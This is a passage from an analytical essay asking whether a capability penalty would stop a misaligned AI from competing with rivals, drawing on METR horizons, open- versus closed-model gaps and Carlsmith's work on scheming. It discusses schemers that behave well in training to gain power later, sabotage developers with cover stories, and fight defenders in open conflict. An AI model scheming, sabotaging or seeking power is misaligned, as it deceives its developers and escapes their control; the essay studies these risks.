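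It is also unclear what losing "half" of a horizon means. Suppose a model has a 16-hour horizon and the same chance of failing in every hour of a task. Its hourly success rate is about 95.8%. If a penalty lowered this to 91.7%, its horizon would fall to eight hours. The penalty would reduce the hourly success rate by about 4% and the horizon by 50%, and the calculation in months makes sense only for the reduction in horizon. METR likewise warns in its January note that doubling a horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over to AI.

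Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), included more tasks that require judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. An AI plotting against a rival would presumably need such judgement.

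AI may be improving more slowly at real work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks there than METR's trend implies. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on that trend predict. If useful capability doubled once a year, a system that lost half of it would be a year behind, and one that lost 90% would be 40 months behind.

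The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score, but its points don't convert into months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, found that the best models anyone could download trailed the leading closed models by an average of 8 points, or four months, in the first part of 2026. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were also 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. Nobody has shown how many points a model would lose if its efficiency fell by half.

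### Gaps between real models

Still, gaps between real models give a sense of scale. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them, are usually somewhat behind the best closed models. Epoch's four-month figure dates from May. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

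The gap depends on the skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer delay for hacking and related skills. It may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that limits on access to chips, and on copying the behaviour of closed models, might put Chinese models nine months behind. The last column of this table assumes a four-month doubling time:

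| Model or group | Time behind | Level penalty that would cause the same delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 41% |
| Leading open-weight models in early 2026 | 4 months | 50% |
| Amazon Ergo | 177 days | 64% |
| GLM-5.3, on cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | 65% to 70% |
| Chinese models, in a pessimistic estimate | 9 months | 79% |

An AI that lost half its capability would thus be about as far behind its rival as the best open-weight models were behind the best closed ones. That gap is a clear disadvantage, but it isn't a reason to call those models harmless.

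The leading closed models are much closer together. On Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had the highest score on 5 February, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro two weeks after that, and GPT-5.5 Pro after another seven weeks. The top score rose by about three and a half points over that period, and the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the real order may have been different.

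The leaders were still close in November. TheZvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led one index at its most expensive setting but tied with its competitors at a cheaper one. If a 5% penalty had delayed Gemini 3.1 Pro by nine days, it would have led for five days instead of fourteen. If it had been delayed by four months, it would never have led.

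### Which goals survive training

How small a gap matters depends on the contest. Before an AI competes with other systems, the many goals it could acquire compete during training, which tends to favour those that earn more reward. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith asks whether this tendency would rule out schemers, models that perform well in training so that they can gain power later.

A schemer has to do extra thinking to work out that good behaviour now serves its later aims, and to keep checking whether it is time to act. If it also sabotages its developers' work, it needs cover stories. Carlsmith calls these "speed costs". For a rough estimate, he imagines a network that can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If a schemer uses ten of those steps to decide to behave well, it loses about 0.1% of the computation it could have used to earn reward.

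Many different goals can lead to scheming, so training could produce a schemer whose goal is simpler to represent than the one its developers intended. Carlsmith estimates that the simpler goal would save at most about 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter model's parameters. He therefore thinks the extra thinking that scheming requires probably hurts a model more than the simpler goal helps it, though either effect could be too small to change the outcome. Choices such as when to stop training, or how much room to give a model to reason, might matter far more.

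In the toy model, noise can almost completely hide a small penalty. With luck of a factor of two, a system with a 0.1% penalty still has a 49.96% chance of winning one comparison, and it would take about a million independent comparisons to reduce that to 15%. Training makes huge numbers of small adjustments, so a tiny penalty could matter if each adjustment reflected it accurately. But training adjusts one model step by step, and may never try the small change that would remove the penalty.

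Carlsmith also describes something close to goal–heuristic entanglement. He imagines two equally intelligent people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other to earn money he will later use to make paperclips. The enthusiast would probably be better at it, because he would develop tastes and habits that suit the work. A model that cared about its training tasks might have the same advantage over a schemer. Carlsmith finds the argument speculative and gives it little weight. Overall, he estimated about a 25% chance that standard training methods would produce a schemer, if the model was goal-directed, understood its situation and was somewhat more capable than people.

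*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* puts the chance of scheming at about 15% for the first models that can make alignment research ten times faster. The post bases this mainly on the idea that models learn mostly harmless patterns of reasoning from human text, not on speed costs. It argues that those costs probably don't matter for models such as DeepSeek-R1, which can reason at length. The author gives a 75% chance that, if such a model began its reasoning with a short passage of scheming, further training would not remove it, even with a mild penalty for long answers.

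Developers could try to make scheming take more effort by putting models under time pressure or setting more convincing traps. A schemer would then have to think harder about whether an opportunity was real. But too much time pressure would also make honest models less useful.

If training is sensitive enough, a penalty of a fraction of a percent could prevent a dangerous goal from forming, even though it would hardly weaken an AI that already had the goal. Training would also tend to remove goals that greatly reduced reward, so those that survive will usually have carried only a small penalty on the training tasks. The penalty could still be large when the AI tries something new.

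### Competition for customers

Companies that sell AI can survive with a much larger gap. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports the research firm RedMonk's argument that raw capability matters less once a model is good enough for practical work. It also reports that Kimi K3 costs about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8.

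Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT. People who care about price are probably more likely to use such a service, so the figure may overstate how widely these models are used elsewhere. But it suggests that a model can be several months behind and still have many users.

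The most capable model may be unpopular. TheZvi describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but bad at working out what its users want, and says most of the feedback was negative.

Competition for customers therefore does little to keep out AIs with unusual goals. If a penalty halved an AI's efficiency at everything, its developer might have to cut prices, but the AI could still find plenty of work. If the penalty applied only when the AI pursued its own goal, customers wouldn't notice it. Either way, a penalised AI could gain access to many companies' computers without being the best product.

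### Open conflict

In open conflict, a gap that customers would ignore could decide the outcome, but the side with more resources may still win. If extra computing power makes up directly for lost efficiency, an AI with a 5% penalty needs about 5.3% more hardware to match its rival. A penalised AI at a large company could therefore be stronger than an unpenalised one at a small company.

The length of the conflict matters too. Christiano considered a single race for control the best case for an inefficient project, presumably because one stroke of luck can be enough to win. If the two sides compete for years, luck has more time to average out and a growth penalty has more time to build up. A 5% level penalty would probably not decide a short conflict unless the two sides were otherwise almost identical. A 50% penalty would make the penalised AI a clear underdog, with about a one-in-four chance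 of winning in the toy model, and a 90% penalty would leave it almost no chance unless it had far more resources.

Public comparisons may understate the gap in such a conflict. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the ones they sell. A misaligned AI might be one of those, while the defenders use models that anyone can buy. With a four-month doubling time and a three-month lead over the defenders' models, a penalty of about 41% would remove the AI's lead. A 5% penalty would reduce it by nine days.
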